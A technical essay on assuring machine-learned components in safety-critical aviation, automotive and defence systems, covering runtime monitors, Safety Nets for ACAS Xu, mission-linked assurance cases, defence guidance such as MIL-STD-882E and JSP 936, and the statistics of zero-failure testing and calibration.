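Monitors work best when someone already knows the right answer for every input. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close, because the ACAS X tables that PyCASX compresses into neural networks provide reference answers. However, those tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight management computer may have 512 MB.

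Compression errors tend to occur where they matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five widely used networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of cases where the tables called for no action, but in only 57–70% of cases where they called for a turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most earlier research had checked single outputs of such networks, not what happens when each turn changes the next input.

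The Safety Net, which Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, introduced for this problem, keeps a list of the network's mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, build one as follows:

1. They train the network on every entry in the table.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
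3. They store each entry that the network got wrong, together with the right advice.
4. In flight, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest entry and looks for it in the stored list. If the entry is there, the system uses the stored advice, and otherwise it asks the network.

The network is trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a serious fault. Christensen and colleagues argue convincingly that this is acceptable here because the network has to reproduce a known table, not handle new data. A poor network is no less safe than a good one, because it only makes the list longer.

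For horizontal manoeuvres, 40 small networks got 99.65% of the entries right, and the whole system needs 4.76 MiB. For vertical manoeuvres, nine networks got 97.77% right. The remaining 2.23% is about 800,000 entries, so that system needs 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the list. Both systems would fit on current hardware. But the study used simplified tables. The horizontal one fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues expect a full version to be considerably larger.

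The guarantee of correct advice is also limited to the entries in the table, and real encounters fall between them. The original system blends the values of neighbouring entries, while this Safety Net rounds to the nearest one, so the two may give different advice. Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous regions for their version, but for a much smaller set of situations. Both versions guarantee only that the advice matches the table, so any mistake in the table remains.

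Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is necessary. They compress the tables into binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions with the duplicate branches merged. A diagram gives exactly the table's advice for every entry, needs no list of corrections, and lets engineers check properties of the whole logic. This seems a strong objection to using a network when a complete table exists. Neither a diagram nor a Safety Net can be built for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can list every possible camera image and its right answer.

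### Watching a taxiing aircraft

A monitor that has no table of right answers can still compare the network's output with an independent measurement. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly on aircraft that steer themselves along a runway or taxiway. In Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system, a network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

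*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace design that puts monitors around a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. Three monitors estimate the same distance without the network, one from GPS, one by finding the painted line with conventional image processing, and one by adding up accelerations measured on board. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then calculates the aircraft's position and where it would stop if it braked, and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed.

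The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard for bounding the flight behaviour of drones that contain complex functions. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. It used AGREE to verify the contracts in the AADL model and Resolute to build the assurance case from the same model. A reviewer can therefore trace the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway to particular monitors, without assuming that the network is correct.

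To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, as they did with a network trained on afternoon images and run at noon. These demonstrations of single cases show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail.

NASA has flown drones with a comparable arrangement, in which the safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024). In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report another case, a robot arm for capturing space debris. The arm's hardware and software were modelled in AADL, and its monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected. In the trials, some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware, which is a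 reason to test monitors on the real machine as well.

### Monitors that need perception

The taxiing design depends on the aircraft having several ways to measure its own position. Pedestrians do not broadcast their positions, so a monitor for the pedestrian detector has to find them itself, which makes it another perception system with its own errors. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a vehicle's position, but this is much less clear for pedestrians.

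A monitor helps less when it fails from the same causes as the component it checks. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or obscured centreline markings among the causes of an aircraft drifting off line. Snow on the markings could stop both the network and a monitor that detects the painted line from working, although GPS would still work. If a pedestrian detector and its monitor each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. But if half of each one's misses are the same pedestrians, hidden by thick fog, both will miss about one pedestrian in 200.

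The warehouse robot shows that a system can report success when it has failed. In one test, the controller spun the robot faster than its positioning system allowed and then drove it towards the dock. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had docked when it was still 0.26 metres away. A monitor that relied on the same position estimate would not have detected the error.

Contracts and monitors can handle errors of limited size. Engineers can include the error in the contract, as the warehouse team did when it turned 0.40 metres into a reported 1.6, and they can limit the turning rate so that the positioning system meets its guarantee. A monitor that checks those limits would have caught the fast spin before the false docking. However, a margin on the reported distance does not help when the detector misses a person completely, because there is no reported distance to apply it to.

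The best way to handle missed objects is to give the monitor a simpler task than the network's. The network has to decide whether something is a pedestrian. A monitor based on lidar or radar could check only whether something solid is in the way, and brake if so. This check requires no definition of a pedestrian, and lidar and radar have different weaknesses from a camera. However, the car will also brake for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

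Developers can also look for missed objects in recordings after a drive. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 5 metres, and the recording shows the pedestrian in full view at 15, the detector missed them at that distance. Finding such misses helps the team improve the detector but can't prevent them during the drive. The contract's guarantee that the detector reports *every* obstacle therefore remains an assumption, which the detector will sometimes violate, and the team has to decide whether to accept a measured miss rate instead.

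### Fallbacks with hazards of their own

Needless braking matters because stopping is not always safe. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the driver following 10 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 15 metres, so it hits the first. An aircraft that stops on an active runway is in the way of the next one to land. A drone's kill switch may prevent a mid-air collision but drop the drone on someone below.

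For Collins Aerospace's design, Cofer lists keeping the aircraft on the runway and avoiding unnecessary stops there as separate requirements. The command to slow down is meant to satisfy both. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. In the car example, cutting the speed from 10 to 5 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 15 metres to 5. Having several monitors also lets the aircraft keep moving when one of them loses its signal.

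Engineers can also give the fallback its own contract. An emergency stop relies on the traffic behind keeping its distance, and a manual override relies on an attentive operator. Once these assumptions are in the model, AGREE can check whether any other part of the system guarantees them. No part of the car can guarantee what the driver behind will do, so the designers have to justify that assumption with evidence from real traffic or choose a gentler fallback.

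## Arguing from mission outcomes in defense programmes

A fallback that prevents accidents can still cause harm by ending the mission. If a surveillance drone lands whenever its monitor trips, it won't hit anyone, but the convoy that relied on its pictures may drive into an ambush. Engineers in defence programmes therefore often start with the mission. They hold that judging whether a learned component is good enough requires knowing which task it serves, who else would notice its mistakes, and how people would do the task without it. A detector that misses one person in ten may be adequate for estimating crowd size, but not for checking that a firing range is empty.

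The system model then has to connect mission tasks to system functions, functions to claims about components, and claims to evidence. The argument that follows these links is a *mission-linked assurance case*, and its top claim is about a mission outcome.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), supports arguing from mission outcomes. The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs from an AI component if the overall outcome is still safe, secure and ethical. It thinks this may be a key difference from assuring traditional software, and warns that programmes that don't allow for it could lose the benefits of AI unnecessarily.

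### Mission threads

*Mission engineering* treats a whole mission, including its people, organisations and equipment, as the system to design. *Mission Engineering* (Dahmann and Parasidis, 2024) describes how the US Department of Defense does this. A *mission thread* lists the activities of a mission in order, without naming who performs them. The department's standard thread for attacking a target is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A *mission engineering thread* assigns each activity to particular systems and people.

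Their invented example is a Canadian invasion of Washington state in 2040. An RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft finds a possible target. Analysts on the ground send a U-2 to photograph it and confirm that it is a tank brigade, which the RC-135 then tracks. A command post chooses a weapon, a rocket crew fires it, and the U-2 photographs the result. This sequence is one thread, a different combination of systems would make another, and all the threads together form the mission architecture.

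SysML can represent all this with the same activity, internal block and sequence diagrams that MITRE recommended for its ground vehicle, but the parts are now whole aircraft and command posts. In the activity diagram, each system or organisation has a lane for the steps it performs. MITRE's modellers keep generic platforms in one layer and specific aircraft and weapons in a second, then build each mission from the second layer.

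To judge a new technology, the team adds it to the diagrams and simulates the mission many times with and without it. In the example, the team adds an autonomous drone with an advanced imaging sensor, which could help find, track and assess targets. The team measures success by the share of invading troops that reach Seattle within six days, and aims for 25% or less. Supporting measures, such as the number of troops detected and weapons fired, help explain the result. If the defenders have weapons left over, for instance, they may have run out of targets or lacked the data to aim at them. A count of the surviving targets can rule out the first explanation.

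Dahmann and Parasidis suggest that the drone might make no difference, because the U-2 already supplies similar pictures. A buyer could use that finding, but a safety engineer would learn very little from it, because the mission result could be the same whether the drone's image-recognition network was good or bad. The simulation also takes the drone's performance as an input, so it cannot confirm that performance.

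The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends including an AI component's expected characteristics in the system model as parameters before the component is built. A team can then vary these parameters to find out how well the component would have to perform for the mission to succeed.

### The 2025 claims-based framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for building the argument. The team, from the department's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, worries that separate reviews miss dangers that fall between them. Security testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group then tests whether a misleading pattern in front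 of the camera can make the robot move dangerously. A single argument should expose such gaps and save developers from repeating tests for each office.

Every system gets the same top claim. Within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Each programme has to work out what the scope, the outcomes and the unacceptable risks are, in three phases:

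1. **Prepare for assurance.** The team describes the mission need, the architecture, the expected use and foreseeable misuse, and identifies the AI components. It breaks the top claim into smaller ones, decides what evidence each needs and who will review it, and records all this in an assurance plan.
2. **Establish assurance.** The team assesses the system, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. An assessment can be a test, a simulation, an audit or a survey. The team repeats the cycle until the reviewers accept the case for the top claim.
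3. **Maintain assurance.** Once the system is in service, the team monitors it, controls changes, responds to incidents and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes.

The architecture description in the first phase is the natural place for a system model, although Kapusta and colleagues do not require one. They expect teams to reuse evidence from existing safety, security and test processes.

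Their treatment of residual risk assumes that no system is free of risk. They define risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability, and count damage to the mission as a harm, like an injury. Decision-makers should weigh both the known risks that remain and the risk that the team has misunderstood them. For example, a team that has tested a detector only in summer may know the summer miss rate well, but not knowing how the detector performs in winter is also a risk.

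The framework has no numerical limit for acceptable risk. A system counts as assured when the relevant stakeholders are confident enough in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. This realistically reflects who decides, but two programmes with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework and acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

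### From a flood rescue to a person detector

Mission engineering also suits civilian work such as disaster response, and a rescue makes a simpler example than a battle. Suppose drones search a flooded town, and the mission requirement is to locate at least 90% of the stranded people within six hours. A learned component picks out people in thermal images, and an analyst confirms each detection before a boat sets out. Flight simulations suggest that the drones will photograph 98% of the people in time. In trials, analysts confirmed 98% of the correct detections. The overall result is

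*share located = share photographed × share detected × share confirmed*

The detector therefore has to find at least 0.90 ÷ (0.98 × 0.98), or 93.7%, of the people in the images. The team rounds this up to 94%. The network finds 95% in a test, so the mission should locate about 91%.

The table sets out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation and marks what each node points to in the system model:

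| Node | Content | Element in the system model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The search locates at least 90% of stranded people within six hours, without unacceptable risk | Mission requirement |
| Context | A flooded town, with wind below 10 m/s | Operational domain |
| Strategy | Argue over every step of the mission thread and every hazard | Activity diagram and list of hazards |
| Goal 2 | The drones photograph 98% of the people | Requirement on the drones, linked to the simulation |
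| Goal 3 | The detector finds at least 94% of the people in the images | Derived requirement on the detector's block |
| Solution for Goal 3 | A result of 95% on images the developers had not seen | Verification case, linked to the dataset and the network's version |
| Goal 4 | Analysts confirm 98% of correct detections | Requirement on the analysts' task |
| Goal 5 | The risk of a drone hitting a person or a helicopter is acceptable | Hazards and the monitors that limit them |
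| Goal 6 | The responsible official accepts the remaining risk | None, because this is a person's decision |

If the model stores the formula as a constraint, engineers can see how a change elsewhere in the mission affects what the detector must achieve. For example, if tired analysts confirmed only 95% of correct detections, the detector would have to find 96.7% of the people, and an unchanged network that met the earlier requirement could now fail.

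### Connecting the argument to the model

If the argument sits in a separate document, someone has to update it by hand whenever the model changes. The Object Management Group, which maintains SysML, also maintains the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) to help tools handle such arguments. A metamodel defines the kinds of element a model can contain and how they may connect. SACM represents claims, reasoning, references to evidence and the relationships between them as separate elements. A reviewer can therefore dispute whether the 95% result supports Goal 3 without disputing the result itself.

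SACM can also mark a claim as needing support, assumed true, or defeated by counter-evidence. Words in a claim can refer to elements elsewhere, so "the detector" in Goal 3 can point to the detector's block. If someone renames or replaces the block, a tool can find the affected claim.

A *model-connected safety case* uses such references to build part of the argument automatically. An engineer writes a pattern with blanks, such as "[part] keeps the risk of [hazard] acceptable". A tool searches the model for each hazard and the part that controls it, and fills in the blanks. If someone adds a hazard that no part controls, the tool can produce an unsupported claim, which a reviewer can easily notice.

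Resolute, the tool that Collins Aerospace used for its taxiing aircraft, generates arguments from AADL models. Engineers write claims in the model and rules for what would support them. One rule might be that a drone's steering is safe if every path from the learned component to the motors passes through a working monitor. Resolute follows the connections and reports whether the claim holds. If an engineer later adds a direct connection to the motors, the claim fails the next time Resolute runs.

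Resolute can show from the model that a monitor is on every path, but showing that the monitor works takes other evidence, such as a proof or a test report. Generated arguments therefore seem most useful for claims about structure, which engineers often invalidate by accident. The reasons for trusting a learned component usually concern its data and tests, and someone still has to write that part of the argument.

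### AMLAS, a method for the component's part of the argument

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this purpose. The US guidebook on autonomous systems recommends it for assurance cases that include learned components. AMLAS begins after engineers have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided what the component must do to control them. It has six stages, shown here for the flood detector:

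1. **Scoping.** The team describes the component, its role and its surroundings, and sets out the safety requirements that the system places on it. Here, the detector must find enough people for the rescue to reach them in time.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, such as finding 94% of people, including in rain and when only their heads are above water.
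3. **Data management.** The team specifies, collects and checks the data, and keeps separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Model learning.** It trains candidate models, tests them internally, and records why it chose one type of model and its settings.
5. **Model verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check the model against the stage-two requirements, using data that played no part in development.
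6. **Model deployment.** The team integrates the model, tests it within the whole system, and plans how to detect wrong outputs and conditions that break its assumptions.

Each stage has an argument pattern, which the team completes using the documents it produced at that stage. The six completed arguments together support a claim such as Goal 3. The team may have to return to an earlier stage if any stage gives a poor result.

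AMLAS adds to the mission calculation an argument for why a result of 94% on a particular dataset should predict performance in a flood. It mainly covers supervised models trained before deployment. It also relies on the earlier system analysis, so if nobody has identified drowning children as a separate concern, the stage-two requirements will probably omit them.

### What the official guidance requires

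Defence ministries ask for many of these links, but not all of their documents are binding. The two US guidebooks for developmental testing, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, offer advice. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains mandatory procedures for operational testing, which takes place in realistic conditions of use. JSP 936 is a directive to UK defence staff.

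Safety engineers in US programmes also use the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. In September 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version.

| Document | What teams should model or record | What it leaves to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Testable requirements, and models that mission engineers, systems engineers and testers share | The modelling method and the performance limits |
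| US Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems | Which decisions the system makes, what it must know, how to judge the decisions, and in which conditions it makes them | The choice of test methods and the form of the argument |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Data cards, model cards, a mission-based risk assessment and a monitoring plan | The performance limits and whether to use a formal system model |
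| MIL-STD-882E | Hazards, their severity, and how much control software has over them | How to analyse a trained network |
| JSP 936 | Requirements with operating conditions and data distributions, hazards, and an AI architecture that traces to requirements | The development lifecycle and how often to monitor |

The autonomy guidebook comes closest to the mission-first view. The department tells testers to derive formal requirements for autonomy from mission requirements, and to combine the evidence into one assurance argument. They should start with many cheap simulations of single components, then use the results to choose the most informative cases to run in accurate, expensive tests. If the results of the two kinds of test differ, the simulation usually has a flaw, so the team repairs it and repeats the earlier tests. The department also accepts weaker evidence about the autonomy itself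 if a validated runtime monitor can block its unacceptable decisions.

DoD Manual 5000.101 is stricter about data. Developers and testers share one test set, but testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. The independent set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar inputs. Program managers must give testers access to the training data and technical details of the model. The mapping from a model's capabilities to operational and system requirements is the link that matters most to a mission-linked argument, but the manual makes it optional, listing it only among the things that testing "may include".

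#### Control categories and rigour in MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E starts from hazards. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry association, engineers take an identified hazard and work out how much control the software has over it. They combine this category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index, which determines the level of rigour, meaning the safety tasks they must complete. An index of 1 is the most demanding:

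| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: another safeguard must also fail | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: people use its information but need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
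| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a learned component steers the rescue drones around helicopters. A collision could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. If nothing else can prevent the collision, the component is in category 1, with an index of 1. Adding an independent monitor with time to intervene moves it to category 2, but the index stays at 1. The team needs enough redundancy for category 3 to get the less critical index of 2. A monitor therefore reduces criticality less here than engineers' arguments for monitors might suggest.

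At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If it leaves these tasks incomplete, the hazard counts as high risk. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives further guidance on these tasks. But analysing a neural network's code mostly confirms that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, so the programme has to decide what analysis of the data and trained weights would be equally rigorous. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for defining few specific mitigations for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the automotive standard.

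#### JSP 936 and system cards

The UK ministry writes that with machine learning, traceability is often lost at the low-level requirements, the ones a programmer would code from. A team that cannot break down a high-level requirement must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. The team must also report any new hazards from the AI to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

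Teams may argue that an AI component is no riskier than the technology or person it replaces. If a network takes over route planning, for example, its risk of failure should be no greater than a human planner's. But the ministry forbids AI in any application where weak requirements, lost traceability or unpredictable behaviour create too much risk. The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development.

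System cards come from a later companion document, the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker explains that a model card covers one model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, while a system card covers the system around it. The UK research centre CETaS (2024) had earlier published a system card template for national security. The Defence AI Centre wants the card to be a "single source of truth" for system-level risks and the operating environment.

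Engineers usually want the system model to be the authoritative source for operating limits. If people maintain the model and the commanders' card by hand, the card may still show a wind limit of 10 m/s after an engineer has lowered it to 8 m/s in the model. Generating the card from the model would avoid this conflict and let commanders read the limits without learning SysML.

### Testing the mission-first view

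An average mission result can hide a serious weakness in a component. Suppose 20 of every 100 stranded people are children, and the detector finds 99% of the adults but only 79% of the children. The detector still finds 95% of people overall, so the rescue meets its target even though the rescue locates only about 76% of the children. Other parts of the system can also hide a component's weakness. If helicopter crews happen to spot most of the people the detector misses, the mission will look successful until fog grounds the helicopters.

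Kapusta and colleagues can answer this objection because their top claim covers unacceptable risks as well as intended outcomes. The rescue team can add a goal for children and another for nights without helicopters. MIL-STD-882E also requires engineers to assess each hazard, however well the mission goes. These answers work for weaknesses that somebody has thought of. They suggest that a mission claim should sit above a hazard analysis like the carmakers' and never replace it.

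A second worry is that the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, although it had no learned component. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise, and the long record of successful missions helped to hide the hazard.

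Defenders reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. The US guidebook on autonomous systems tells teams to record and answer *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false. For Goal 3, one defeater might be that the test images show people standing on roofs, while many flood victims cling to trees. Recording defeaters should help if the critics are independent and have time to examine the argument. A team that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it already knows how to answer. The independent test data in DoD Manual 5000.101 seem a stronger safeguard, since developers cannot tune a model to images they have never seen.

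A claim can also be linked to evidence that does not support it. A tool may mark Goal 3 as supported because it has a link to a test report, even if the report describes an older network or images of dry streets. With better links, a tool could catch some of these mistakes by checking that the report covers the current version, that 95% exceeds 94%, and that no test image was also a training image. It cannot easily determine whether the images resemble a flood. In SACM, a reviewer can explain why the test is relevant by attaching a separate argument to the link itself, much like the assurance claim points in ISO/PAS 8800.

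The US Department of Defense warns that assurance cases can be slow and expensive to maintain, that they become intricate for complex systems, and that overall confidence in them is hard to calculate. Programmes will probably have to reserve the most detailed arguments for components whose errors could kill someone or ruin the mission.

Reuse is also difficult because an argument from one mission may not hold in another. An engineer can copy the rescue drone's block, along with its 95% test result, into a model of a wildfire search in minutes. But the 94% requirement came from the flood mission's other figures, and hot ground may hide people in thermal images. The team has to recalculate the requirement and test the detector again, even though the drone and its network are the same.

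## Whether a measured error rate can replace a specification

The rescue drone's 95% is one of several measured rates that engineers use in place of a specification. The stop-sign detector had to be right in 95% of frames, and the braking contract needed a miss rate because no detector reports every obstacle. A rate is attractive because a tool can compare it with a limit even when nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

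A measured error rate cannot completely replace a specification. Before testers can count a pedestrian detector's misses, someone has to decide, for example, whether a person behind a shop window counts as a pedestrian. The labels on the test images record such decisions, along with the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and the detector misses only those same pedestrians, the test shows no misses.

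### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a detector has an unknown probability *p* of missing a stop sign, and each sign is an independent trial. The chance that it finds all *n* signs in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

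*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A detector that finds all 3,000 signs in a test has a miss rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If it misses one, that upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ 3,000, or 0.16%.

The same formula works for failures per hour, with hours of operation in place of signs:

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle running nonstop | 1,000 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
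| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last target is the usual one for catastrophic failures of airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that it is not excessive. Even if aircraft met it, a fleet of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also point out that the official target excludes software faults, so regulators have not asked anyone to demonstrate it for software by testing.

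Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with a different argument. If an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the observer should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing before giving even odds that the program will last another billion hours.

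Faster computers are of limited help in demonstrating very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that if a system needs only one input a day in service and can be tested on one every 0.1 seconds, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission would take about 16 months. A flight controller takes at least ten inputs a second, so the same target allows only one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. A pedestrian detector also processes many frames a second. Testers can replay recorded drives quickly, but someone has to drive those hours first and label the recordings.

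The formula also assumes that the team fixed the component and its settings before the test. Zero-failure testing accepts a product only if it completes a set number of trials without failing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a classifier's operating point after such a test could make the result too optimistic. Testing many networks and reporting the best creates a similar problem. Suppose 20 networks each have a true miss rate of exactly 3 ÷ *n*, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect result, but the chance of at least one perfect result is 64%.

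### Errors that coincide

Video frames are rarely independent trials. The stop-sign example had 1,000 frames, 50 for each of 20 signs. If the detector got every frame right, a tester who counted frames would claim a miss rate below 0.3%. Counting signs instead gives a limit of about 14%, which is more defensible because misses tend to cluster by sign.

Independence has an even larger effect when engineers combine error rates. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car is in danger only if it misses the same pedestrian in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is

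*0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰*

If a pedestrian missed once is missed in every frame, the probability of missing the pedestrian throughout is 10⁻². Both detectors have the same 1% error rate per frame.

Real detectors presumably fall in between. Suppose a network never detects one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses each of the others independently in about 0.9% of frames. The miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the chance of ten misses in a row is about 1 in 1,000, almost entirely because of the pedestrians the network never detects. A team should therefore measure misses per pedestrian rather than calculate them from the rate per frame.

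Software engineers met this problem when they tried to get high reliability by running several programs and taking a majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two fail together about three times in 10¹² inputs. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

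Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that components built by teams who never talk to each other can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians in fog and none in clear weather, and a tenth of all pedestrians appear in fog. Each detector misses 1% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. But in fog both miss one pedestrian in 100, even if their misses there are unrelated, which makes one in 1,000 overall.

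Shared equipment can add to the problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that use learned components, notes that redundant parts may share software, communication, calibration or power.

Testing can reveal dependence between failures but can't easily rule it out. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. A team that took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

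### Types of uncertainty and calibration

A miss rate of 1% can be uncertain because too few tests support it, and a single detection can be uncertain because the image is blurred. Collecting more data helps with the first problem but not the second.

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as having few training images of wheelchairs. Engineers can estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or from things the sensors do not measure. The National Academies recommend tracing its sources, because better cameras or more careful labelling may remove some of it. Some will remain because, for example, a car's cameras cannot record what is hidden around a corner.

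The distinction affects what a vehicle should do. If an object 100 metres ahead is unclear, the car can slow down and get a better look. But an object of an unfamiliar type may stay unfamiliar however close the car gets, so the car should keep well away from it.

To act on a component's uncertainty, the rest of the system needs accurate confidence values. A component is *well calibrated* if the predictions it gives probability *p* come true with frequency *p*. For example, when it gives a 99% probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of three places, the pedestrian should go to one of them in 99% of such cases.

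Calibration is not the same as accuracy. If 3% of images contain a pedestrian, a detector that reports a 3% probability for every image is perfectly calibrated and useless. Good calibration on average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects with 90% confidence:

| Weather | Reports at 90% confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 840 | 93% |
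| Fog | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A detector can be perfectly calibrated overall, yet a planner that relies on its 90% confidence in fog could be wrong four times in ten. The National Academies therefore want testers to measure both error rates and calibration within each scenario. They report that calibration takes comparatively little data, as long as the data closely match the conditions in which the component will operate.

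Testing seems able to show whether a reported confidence of around 90% is justified. Very high confidence values, like very low failure rates, are hard to verify because they require so many test cases. To show that a reported 99.999% is justified, testers need about 300,000 independent cases without an error.

### Recording uncertainty in SysML v2

A system model that stores only "miss rate = 0.1%" leaves out how much testing supports the figure. Standard SysML v2 can already record this:

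```
item def MissRateEvidence {
    attribute trials : Integer;
    attribute misses : Integer;
    attribute upperLimit : Real;
    assert constraint { misses > 0 or upperLimit >= 3.0 / trials }
}
```

The last line raises a flag when an engineer enters a limit of 0.01% based on 3,000 error-free trials. It cannot check whether the trials were independent or resembled real driving.

*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* proposes a fuller vocabulary, based on a 2024 Object Management Group standard called Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling. Its main constructs are labels that a modeller attaches to ordinary elements:

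| Construct | What it records |
|---|---|
| Belief statement | Part of the model that the modeller believes but may be wrong about, with an optional period of validity |
| Uncertainty | An uncertain element, whether the cause is lack of knowledge or randomness, and whether the judgement is subjective |
| Indeterminacy source | Where the uncertainty comes from, such as missing information or a sensor with too little resolution |
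| Indeterminacy specification | A condition that a tool can evaluate, such as "the radar is blocked" |
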